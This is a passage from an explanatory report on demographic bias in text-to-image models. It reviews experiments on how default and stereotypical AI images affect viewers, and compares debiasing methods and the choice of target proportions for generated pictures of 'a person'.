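If a person starts with an estimate of 60% and sees six pictures, all of men, the estimate rises to 90% when *k* is 2 and to 69% when *k* is 20, but barely changes when *k* is 2,000. Everyone has seen thousands of people, so pictures of "a person" could hardly change anyone's estimate of how many people are women. The pictures might still change who comes to mind first, which is closer to what worries people who call the default a stereotype, but Vlasceanu and Amodio didn't test for that effect.

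AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found effects for more familiar jobs too. In four preregistered experiments, Americans looked at six generated faces, answered questions about each one, and then estimated a percentage. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any faces.

| What participants estimated | Narrow set | Varied set | Estimates after the narrow set | Estimates after the varied set |
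|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chefs, dietitians or journalists who are white | All white | Six races | No significant change | Lower |
| Share of accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors who are men | All men | Half men | Higher | Lower |
| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | All bearded | Varied facial hair | Higher | Lower |
| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | All covered | Half covered | Higher | Lower |

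The narrow sets came from Stable Diffusion XL and the varied ones from versions the researchers had retrained. It made no significant difference whether participants thought the pictures came from AI or from an artist. The main text gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Participants also answered immediately, so some may just have used the six faces to guess.

AlDahoul and colleagues count a lower estimate as less biased, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. If 80% of the people in a job are men, an evenly split set of images is further from the real share than an all-male set.

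The narrow sets were also narrower than the model's default person. When the researchers generated 10,000 images of "a photo of a person", 47% of the people were white, 33% were Black and 65% were men. Six white people in a row would come up only about 1% of the time with that prompt. (Weinmann and colleagues got mostly women from the same model with a differently worded prompt, so even a single model's default gender can reverse.)

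The last two experiments are good evidence that a default image of a named group can pass a stereotype on to viewers. The first two are relevant to the defence of typical-looking defaults. Richter and colleagues worried that pictures might shape the estimates that users judge the pictures by, and the experiment on men's share of jobs shows that they can, at least for a few minutes.

### Links between men and brilliance

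Pictures might also strengthen associations that people don't report. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans use Google to look up either occupations or, as a control, unrelated things such as apples. Those who searched for images of occupations then linked the occupations with one gender slightly more strongly than those who searched for text, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also showed more implicit bias than the control group, and still did three days later, though the researchers consider the implicit results only suggestive.

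*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of generated images with 1,881 Americans, who thought they were evaluating a new image generator. Participants selected each of 12 jobs, including physicist and nurse, from a menu and saw four faces for each. The researchers had made the faces beforehand with Stable Diffusion XL. In the first study, one group saw four faces that fitted the job's gender stereotype, another saw two that did and two that didn't, and a third saw none that did. A fourth group saw three stereotypical faces and one picked at random, which could also fit the stereotype. A comparison group saw only pictures of things like books and birds.

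Everyone then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. A positive score means that someone is faster when words for men share a key with words for brilliance than when words for women do. To compare two groups, the researchers used:

*d* = (difference between the groups' average scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

The stereotypical faces did not raise the scores. The comparison group averaged 0.20, people who saw only stereotypical faces averaged 0.18, and people who saw at least three out of four averaged 0.15. The result makes an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations unlikely. Evenly split faces made no significant difference either, at 0.22. Only the reversed faces, with female physicists and male nurses, lowered the average, to 0.10. That effect then shrank and disappeared in the later studies:

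| Study | Objects only | Reversed faces | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

According to the abstract, the reduction relative to gender-neutral pictures was significant in the first two studies. In the second, however, it was significant only relative to people who had seen no pictures, and only just (*p* = 0.049). The three effects in the table average 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so there may be no effect. Sim and colleagues suggest that the third study failed because the news in early 2025 had exhausted participants, but a very small effect would explain the failure just as well.

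They also suggest that stereotypical faces couldn't add much to a bias that was already strong. That is hard to accept, because scores on this kind of test can go up to 2. Perhaps 48 faces are too few to change an association built up over a lifetime.

This is the best evidence against the claim that a short run of stereotypical pictures makes viewers more biased, and it supports the view that the default is acceptable. It is compatible with AlDahoul and colleagues' findings, because someone can come to think that more accountants are men without changing their view of who is brilliant. In both Sim's first study and Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiment with 130 people, pictures that fitted existing assumptions changed little, while some pictures that went against them had an effect. A male default may therefore preserve an existing assumption more than it creates one.

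Participants in the third study also chose which policy image generators should follow. Of these participants, 44% chose accurate proportions, 32% chose equal numbers of men and women, and 18% chose "it doesn't matter." Only 4% chose showing more women than men to reduce inequality, and 1% chose exaggerating real differences. Richter and colleagues found much less support for an even split, but they had people choose between pictures rather than policies.

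Among women, these preferences depended on the images they had seen. Those who had seen only objects mostly chose accuracy, while those who had seen evenly split or reversed faces mostly chose equality. Men preferred accuracy whatever they had seen. A survey of what users want may therefore partly measure the effect of the images they have already seen, which makes current preferences a weaker argument for current defaults.

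Images can affect what people publish even if they don't change what viewers believe. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. Participants made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available AI images were stereotypical. Awareness of the problem alone didn't stop them from picking stereotypes that seemed harmless.

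### Whether the default person looks typical

People tend to rate AI-generated faces as more attractive than real ones, which challenges the defence that default images show typical-looking people. Alvero and colleagues asked 550 Americans to rate the attractiveness of faces from 1 to 7, with the hair, clothes and background cropped out. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10. Faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points, although the prompts never mentioned looks. GPT Image 1.5, the OpenAI model that Balestri audited, had the largest gap. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* also found that people rated AI-generated faces as more attractive than real ones and remembered the AI-generated faces better.

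Alvero and colleagues also used software to compare the generated faces with profile photographs of professional fashion models. About 23% of the generated faces, and 37% of those from prompts that asked for a woman, scored above the median fashion model. The software's scores agree only moderately with human ratings, so these percentages are rough.

"Typical-looking" is a misleading description of these faces, even where their gender and skin colour are common among the users. The description could be defended in Rosch's sense, where "typical" means central rather than common. A face made by averaging many photographs tends to look more attractive than most of the originals, so a face can be near the middle of human variation and still be unusually attractive. But this defence doesn't help the argument much, because a user who types "a person" and leaves the rest open has not asked for someone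 better-looking than almost everyone they know.

The attractiveness of the generated faces also varied with the group named in the prompt. On the main automated measure, white faces scored 0.61 standard deviations above Black faces in the generated images, compared with 0.23 in photographs of real people. Some of that gap may come from bias in the scoring software, but a constant bias would have affected the photographs equally. This pattern is a stereotype even in the narrow sense, because the models attach a favourable attribute to one group more than to another.

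To test whether such faces affect how people judge others, Alvero and colleagues asked 570 Americans to rate applicants for a customer service job. One group saw eight applicants with AI-generated faces. For the other participants, those eight had either real faces or retouched versions of the same real faces. Everyone also rated the same 12 applicants with real photographs, mixed in with the eight.

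| Ratings of the same 12 applicants | After real faces | After AI-generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced to an interview | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Hireability, 1–7 | (baseline) | 0.15 points lower |
| Trustworthiness, 1–7 | (baseline) | 0.17 points lower |

The retouched faces had no such effect. The applicants with AI-generated faces were themselves rated slightly more hireable and trustworthy, so participants weren't just reacting against fake-looking people.

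A loss of five interviews per hundred applicants would matter if it happened in real hiring, but the researchers chose very attractive AI faces, which averaged 5.75 in the earlier ratings. Ordinary output from most generators would presumably have a weaker effect. The AI-generated and real sets also differed in racial make-up and in how polished they looked, so attractiveness may not be the cause. The study took place in one session, and the effect didn't clearly grow as participants saw more AI-generated faces.

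None of the four positions predicted this harm. It affects real people of any group, and a developer could produce a perfect mix of genders and skin colours without preventing it.

### Looking for oneself in the pictures

People can feel harmed by pictures that barely change anyone's beliefs. Wang and colleagues showed participants photo search results containing mistakes, such as a picture of a woman wrongly labelled as containing an oven. Participants, especially women, found mistakes that reinforced a stereotype more harmful, but these mistakes had minimal effects on their beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Men tended to find it more harmful when the software wrongly labelled pictures of men as containing cosmetics than when it did the same to pictures of women. Felt harm alone is therefore a poor guide, because some of it comes from people defending a stereotype.

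Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, studied how people react to 50 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had made for "a front-facing photo of a person". In 133 online sessions, participants chose 20 of the pictures and arranged them in a diamond with eight rows, from closest to what they had expected at the top to furthest from it at the bottom.

The researchers compared these rankings with how much each picture resembled the other 49. Of the five pictures that most resembled the others, four appeared in 31 to 39 of the diamonds each, compared with about 53 expected by chance. The other, ranked third for resemblance, appeared in 74, but 39 people put it at the very bottom. The picture that people most often put in the top two rows ranked only 40th for resemblance.

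Ghosh and colleagues conclude that what users expect differs greatly from what the model draws. Their evidence also shows that users differ widely from one another. Even the most popular picture reached the top two rows in only 19 of the 133 diamonds, or one in seven. Some of that spread probably comes from people dividing their choices among similar pictures, but it fits the view that no single picture can stand for "a person" to everyone. It also makes it harder to argue that a model could find one typical face that most users have in mind.

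The complaint in the paper's title comes from a separate set of 14 interviews, in which the prompts named a country, a gender or both, so it is evidence about default images of groups rather than about the bare word "person". A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with among the pictures of people and men from Canada, and said it was "pretty sad" to see the country's diversity erased. A Venezuelan woman was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the task because of the sexualised pictures of Venezuelan women.

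Two other interviews show that people can feel left out for different reasons. A man from an Indian city accepted that most pictures of Indians would show rural people, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he had hoped to see one or two people like him. About a third of Indians live in towns and cities, so 50 pictures reflecting that share would almost certainly have included some of them. His complaint is about under-representation, and it supports the view that a skewed default is a bias.

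An Indigenous woman from Bangladesh said of her community, "We're small but we're there." If a group makes up 1% of a country, a random sample of 50 people from that country will include no one from the group about 60% of the time. People from small groups can therefore fail to find themselves in a model's images even when the model has no skew, which fits the view that every picture is partial.

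### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments showed viewers a model's pictures of "a person", labelled as such, and then measured a change in what they believed. Vlasceanu and Amodio came closest on gender, but they presented the pictures as search results for jobs. There is even less evidence on race. The only experiment that tested whether varying race changed viewers' estimates was about jobs, and its all-white pictures had no significant effect.

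Most of the researchers measured effects within minutes. The longest follow-up with a clear result was three days, in Guilbeault and colleagues' study. Some participants in Sim and colleagues' first study retook the test about ten weeks later, but their scores aren't in the main paper. All the experiments with a stated location used Americans, except Ghosh and colleagues' study.

Real users may see thousands of generated pictures over several years. Small effects could add up over that time, or they could fade between pictures. Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often gave more sexist answers on a questionnaire, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 in the second study. The pictures may have influenced them, but it is just as possible that people with such views use image generators more.

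A better test would give people a generator with either a narrow or a varied default for several months. Some weeks after they stopped using it, researchers would ask them to describe "a person" without showing any pictures. If users of the narrow version more often described someone white and young, that would strongly support calling the default a stereotype. If the two groups gave the same descriptions but some users felt left out, the case for changing the default would rest on exclusion instead.

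## What bias mitigation should aim for

A developer who wants to correct a model's default has to decide what to change, and the four positions give different answers.

| Position | What to change | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The default person is a stereotype | The shares of groups under neutral prompts | No group dominates the pictures of "a person" |
| A skewed default is a bias but not a stereotype | The shares and, separately, the attributes attached to each group | The shares match a reference, and no group gets poverty or crime more often than others |
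| A typical-looking default is acceptable | Fidelity to a stated population | The mix matches that population, and explicit requests work |
| No single picture can be neutral | The user's control | Users can see the mix, change it and get what they ask for |

The best-known methods all change the shares of groups, though a few also let the user choose the shares.

### Choosing a target

The shares that a method tries to produce over many images are its target distribution, *q*. If *p* is the share of a group in the model's pictures and *q* is its target share, the aim is to make some distance between the two small. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, use:

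distance = sum over all groups of (*p* − *q*)²

The distance is 0 when every share matches its target, and it can't exceed 2. Other researchers use different formulas, but all of them need a *q*.

| Choice of *q* | Argument for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (demographic parity) | Small groups become visible, and nobody needs statistics | The result depends on how people are divided into groups |
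| A country's population (proportional representation) | The mix looks familiar to users who live there | A company with users in many countries has to pick one or guess each user's location |
| The world's population | It fits the word "person" | No agency counts race worldwide |
| An occupation's workforce | Many users expect it | Past discrimination shaped the workforce, and "a person" has no occupation |
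| The user's own choice | The person who wants the picture decides | Users can exclude people, and many will never set a target |

### One hundred pictures of "a person"

Suppose a developer generates 100 images of "a person" and sorts them into four groups. The table below compares three targets with the default that Balestri found across two commercial models. The US figures come from the 2020 census, with Hispanic people counted under "everyone else". The world figures are rough and come from United Nations estimates, counting Africa's population as Black, Asia's as Asian, Latin America's as "everyone else", and the remaining regions' as white.

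| | White | Black | Asian | Everyone else | Distance from the current default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current default | 96 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Target: US population | 58 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 0.21 |
| Target: equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.68 |
| Target: world population | 14 | 19 | 59 | 8 | 1.05 |

The same pictures are five times as far from the world's population as from the US population, so an auditor can make a model look much better or worse by choosing the target. The target also affects how much a mitigation method appears to improve the model. If a method produced 25 people from each group, the distance to the world's population would fall from 1.05 to 0.16, while the distance to the US population would fall only from 0.21 to 0.16.

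All three targets nevertheless require models to depict fewer white people and more people from every other group. Developers can therefore start correcting this default before they agree on a target, because they would disagree only about when to stop. Someone who thinks the default person is a stereotype might not accept the US target, because white people would still be by far the most common group.

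Giving each race an equal share of pictures produces different results depending on how people are grouped. With the seven groups in FairFace, white, Latino and Middle Eastern people would together get about 43 of every 100 pictures. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) merged those three groups into one because their classifier did not distinguish some groups well. They then gave each of their four groups an equal share, which reduced the three groups' combined share to 25 of every 100 pictures.

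### Why the right mix is not enough

The distance depends only on how many people from each group appear, so a model can match *q* exactly and still stereotype a group. In the earlier invented example, Model 2 drew two groups equally often but showed 90% of one group as poor.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) report in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* that 96 of 100 Stable Diffusion images of "a native american person" showed men, compared with 48 of 100 for "a black person". A developer who used the first prompt to raise the share of Native Americans to a target would add almost only men.

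Correcting one attribute can make another worse. When Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to balance race in pictures of workers, the average gap between the shares of men and women grew from 67 to 74 percentage points. When they balanced gender and race together, the share of people who looked about 40 or older fell from 20% to 15%. They then added an age target and applied it within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met all its targets by drawing young white women and old Black men.

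Adding attributes to the target helps only with those attributes, so Black people in the pictures may still look poorer than white people unless the developer thought to measure poverty. For that kind of stereotype, the natural goal is for the attribute to appear equally often in every group, which requires no population figures. The same goal would be wrong for traditional dress, which differs between countries. Developers therefore need a list of the associations they want to remove, and the tests in *IMPLICIT-Bench* suggest that correction works poorly without one.

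### Pushing each picture toward a chosen group

Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) describe in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, leaves the trained model alone and intervenes while it draws. For gender, it works like this:

1. A lookup table recognises a word in the prompt, such as "firefighter".
2. The program picks a gender at random, using the probabilities in *q*.
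3. At each denoising step, it adds a push toward "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. This push comes on top of classifier-free guidance.

If the push always worked, the shares over many pictures would match *q*. Friedrich and colleagues tested a target of equal shares of men and women on about 150 occupations, with 250 images for each, and accepted anything within four percentage points of an even split. The median fell within that range both for occupations that skewed male in the training data and for those that skewed female. Some individual occupations fell outside it. "Dishwasher" was one of the hardest, because the model also associates the word with the kitchen appliance.

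The method needs no training, and a user can replace the even split with 70/30 or with a country's workforce figures. Friedrich and colleagues also suggest that an advertiser might over-represent a group for a while to draw attention to discrimination. They admit that the same control lets someone make a bias worse.

### Changing the model itself

Shen and colleagues retrain part of the model so that no intervention is needed later. The model generates a batch of pictures, and a classifier estimates each person's gender or race. The program then finds the smallest set of changes that would give the batch the mix in *q*. Suppose the classifier gives four people a 2%, 5%, 10% and 45% chance of being women, and two should be. The smallest change is to make the last two women. The real method averages over random draws from *q* instead of requiring exactly two. Training then moves the model toward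 those changes, with penalties for altering the rest of the picture and for making faces unrealistic.

On 50 occupations not used in training, balancing gender alone cut the average gap between the shares of men and women from 67 to 23 points. A typical split went from about 84/16 to 62/38. Balancing gender and race together cut the gap to 16 points. Even a perfectly balanced model would have a gap of about 10 points, because chance makes 60 pictures of an occupation slightly uneven.

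Shen and colleagues aimed for equal shares by gender and race, but their method also worked for an unequal target. When they asked for 25% older people, they got 24.8% on average, though the share varied by occupation. Each training run took about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, which is too expensive for most users but cheap for a company that trains image models.

Shen and colleagues also found that retraining the network that removes noise sometimes led it to generate faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and people saw as the other. The measured share could then reach *q* even if the share people saw in the images did not. They recommend retraining the text encoder instead.

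Gandikota and colleagues avoid training altogether. In Stable Diffusion, certain layers multiply the list of numbers for each word, *c*, by a matrix *W*, and the result influences what the model draws. The researchers look for a new *W* that makes this total as small as possible:

sum over edited words of |*W* · *c* − *v*|² + sum over protected words of |*W* · *c* − old *W* · *c*|²

Here *v* is the desired result for an edited word. For "doctor", it's the old result plus adjustable amounts of "male" and "female". The second sum keeps words that the developer doesn't want to change close to their old results. Researchers call this a closed-form edit because algebra gives the best *W* exactly, and the calculation takes less than a minute. The program generates test pictures, counts the men and women, adjusts the amounts and repeats until each share is within five percentage points of its target.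 It then protects that word while it edits the others.

The method can be set to any target proportions, but the researchers tested it with equal shares. Across 35 occupations, the average gap between the shares of men and women in the images fell from 67 to 22 percentage points. The researchers checked the results for race only by looking at the images, because they didn't trust classifiers to label race.

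When Shen and colleagues tested the same method, it had a much weaker effect, cutting the gap only from 67 to 59 points. The two teams used different occupations and prompts, so it isn't clear which figure a developer should expect. Results from a method's own inventors are probably a poor guide to how well it will work elsewhere.

### Looking for the worst gap

An average can hide a group that hardly ever appears. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, therefore measure the largest gap they can find:

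gap = largest value, over all rules *f*, of |average of *f* over generated images − average of *f* over reference images|

Each rule *f* assigns a number to every image, for example one value for images of old Black women and another for images of everybody else. The reference images serve as *q* and can come from a balanced collection, census data or a search for the prompt.

This flexibility matters for a prompt such as "A photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC". Six women programmed that early American computer, and most Google Images results show women, but Stable Diffusion mostly drew men. Fair Diffusion nearly achieved an equal split, cutting the gap from 0.40 to 0.03, but it closed only just over half of the gap to the Google results, which fell from 0.69 to 0.32.

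Jung and colleagues also use the gap as a training goal. They keep earlier pictures and rules in memory so that the model doesn't lose its progress on gender when training moves on to race. The table shows average gaps for a few occupations, such as chef and nurse.

| Method | Gender only | Gender, age and race together |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1.18 | 1.89 |
| Closed-form edit | 0.80 | 1.56 |
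| Fair Diffusion | 0.27 | 1.32 |
| Jung and colleagues' training | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The researchers set up the closed-form edit and Fair Diffusion to correct only gender, so the second column isn't a fair comparison. It does show that correcting gender may do little for old women or Black men. The method's name includes the words "proportional representation", but most of the tests had a target close to equal shares because the usual reference was FairFace, which is balanced.

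The measure could also cover stereotypes if someone supplied a reference for them. Jung and colleagues did this for disability, using US health statistics, and found that three versions of Stable Diffusion depicted far too many wheelchair users. But the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined, and 27 attributes produce more than seven billion groups.

### Letting the user declare the target

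Nizam and Davis take no position on which target is right. Their system asks the user to declare one and then reports how close the pictures came. If the user wants figures for a country or the world, a language model looks them up and returns its sources and a confidence score. For "doctor" it returned 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among the prompts:

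pictures for a group ≈ *q* × total number of pictures

On 30 occupations with a version of Stable Diffusion, this reduced the average distance from equal shares of light, medium and dark skin from 0.129 to 0.030. Fair Diffusion reduced it to 0.086. Two older methods that add words or learned tokens to the prompt increased it to 0.378 and 0.335, because they produced mostly dark-skinned people. Nizam and Davis think that captions rarely mention light skin, so asking for it has little effect, while asking for dark skin has a strong effect. The markedness argument predicts this pattern in captions.

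The method adds less than half a second per new prompt and works with any generator that accepts text, including closed commercial ones. But the rounding in its formula can leave out small groups. Native Americans made up 0.7% of the US population in the 2020 census, so their share of a set of 50 pictures is about a third of a picture, which the formula always rounds to zero. If a user asks for a single picture, the formula always assigns it to the largest group, and the lopsided default returns. Picking the group at random, as Fair Diffusion does, solves both problems.

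Nizam and Davis refuse to use some statistics as targets. For "a person suspected of a crime", they use equal shares of six skin types instead of arrest records, which reflect policing patterns. That brought each type to within two points of its target. The exception is sensible, but it means someone must decide which statistics are suitable, even in a system built to leave the choice to users.

### Several people in one picture

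A method that pushes the whole picture toward one group can balance the totals by drawing five Black nurses in one image and five Asian nurses in the next. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, treat each person separately:

1. The model starts drawing as usual. After a few steps, a small detector finds where each person is taking shape.
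2. The program assigns each person one of eight combinations of gender and race at random, with equal chances.
3. For the next six steps, it works out how the picture would change if everyone belonged to that combination, and applies the change only to that person's part of the image.
4. The model finishes the picture normally.

The table gives results for 30 occupations with two to four people per picture. The shares are calculated from the researchers' published scores. Mixing is 1 when no two people in a picture belong to the same combination and 0 when they all do.

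| Model | Method | Men and women overall (larger share first) | Largest racial group overall | Mixing within a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Dev | None | 80/20 | 81% | 0.52 |
| FLUX.1-Dev | One push for the whole picture | 72/28 | 31% or less | 0.29 |
| FLUX.1-Dev | Each person separately | 75/25 | 47% or less | 0.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | None | 68/32 | 71% | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | One push for the whole picture | 65/35 | 30% or less | 0.32 |
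| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Each person separately | 62/38 | 48% or less | 0.83 |

The single push gives the best racial totals but also the most uniform pictures. Which method is better depends on what the developer wants to fix. If the concern is that viewers see one kind of person at a time, the mixing matters more. In a study with 65 raters, the raters found the separately steered pictures more diverse in about nine in ten judgments.

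A picture of three people takes 14.6 seconds instead of 7.8. More seriously, the method doesn't take the prompt into account, so someone who asks for "four male doctors" will still get a random mix, the kind of mistake that embarrassed Google in 2024. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön suggest fixing this with a simple check of the prompt.

### How well correction works on newer models

These figures from October 2026 show that gender is still hard to correct. Even with the new method, FLUX.1-Dev drew three people of one gender for every one of the other. The imbalance within individual occupations may be worse, because the totals combine all 30 occupations, and a surplus of male farmers can cancel out a surplus of female nurses.

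Correcting the default person may also do little for other prompts. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes training FLUX.1-Dev on neutral prompts and then testing it on 200 prompts that named an occupation. The score for gender balance was 0.705 before training and 0.701 after. This is evidence against the hope that fixing the default will also fix stereotypes about jobs, and it is consistent with the two being separate faults.

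Correcting bias can also reduce image quality. *FairFlow* (2026) reports a trade-off between fairness and fidelity on FLUX.1-Dev and a sharper one on Stable Diffusion 3.

All these results come from models that researchers can download and change. Nizam and Davis did test a closed model, DALL-E 2, but it is several generations old.

### Targets that nobody defends

Smith and colleagues surveyed papers from 2022 to 2025 and concluded that the targets in this field are "largely undefended". Researchers typically measure how far a model's images are from an even split, or from workforce statistics, without explaining why that mix would be fair. Few say how large a deviation they would accept. Without such a limit, any reduction can be called a success, and readers can't tell whether a gap of 23 points is small enough. The survey found only two clear examples of papers with both a target and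 a rule for passing.

The survey slightly overcounts the papers that set no limit. It includes Friedrich and colleagues, who set a limit of four percentage points. Gandikota and colleagues stop editing at five. Neither limit has much to do with statistical error. Friedrich and colleagues chose theirs partly because gender isn't strictly binary and birth rates aren't exactly equal. With 250 pictures per occupation, a model equally likely to depict men and women would still fall outside their limit for nearly one occupation in five. Estimating a share to within four points takes about 600 pictures.

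The main complaint is right, and later papers strengthen the case for it. *Debias Anything* (2026) uses equal shares for every attribute, including eyeglasses, so its target is for half of all faces to wear them. This is convenient for testing a method but has no obvious connection with fairness. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, who both worked on the survey, also use equal shares by default without defending them, though users can change the setting.

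### The case for equal shares

Smith and colleagues object that equal shares don't reflect how common each group is, and that a model can reach 50/50 while still serving one group badly. They say people who use equal shares should give a reason, but not that equal shares are wrong. There are several possible reasons for using them.

Under a neutral prompt, equal shares of men and women match the population, so the objection about real proportions does not apply. For race, equal shares guarantee that small groups appear, whereas a random set of 100 pictures that followed the US census would contain no Native Americans about half the time. Equal shares also keep the effects of past discrimination and policing out of the target, which is why Nizam and Davis fall back on them for pictures of crime suspects.

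The second objection is a reason to measure attributes separately, whatever the target. A model that matched the US population perfectly could still draw every Native American as a man.

A target of equal shares for each race changes whenever someone splits or merges a group, so a developer has to justify the categories as well as the equality. The target may also be unpopular. In surveys by Richter and colleagues and by Sim and colleagues, more Americans preferred accurate proportions than an even split, though both surveys asked only about gender. The conflict is sharper for occupations, because matching the workforce and showing that anyone can do the job are both reasonable aims, and a developer can't fully achieve both.

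For "a person", developers could accept a range instead of choosing a single *q*. If equal shares, the US population and the world's population are all defensible targets, then an acceptable set of 100 pictures would have 14 to 58 white people, 12 to 25 Black people, 6 to 59 Asian people and 8 to 25 others. These ranges are wide and depend on crude categories, but the current default still falls outside all four.
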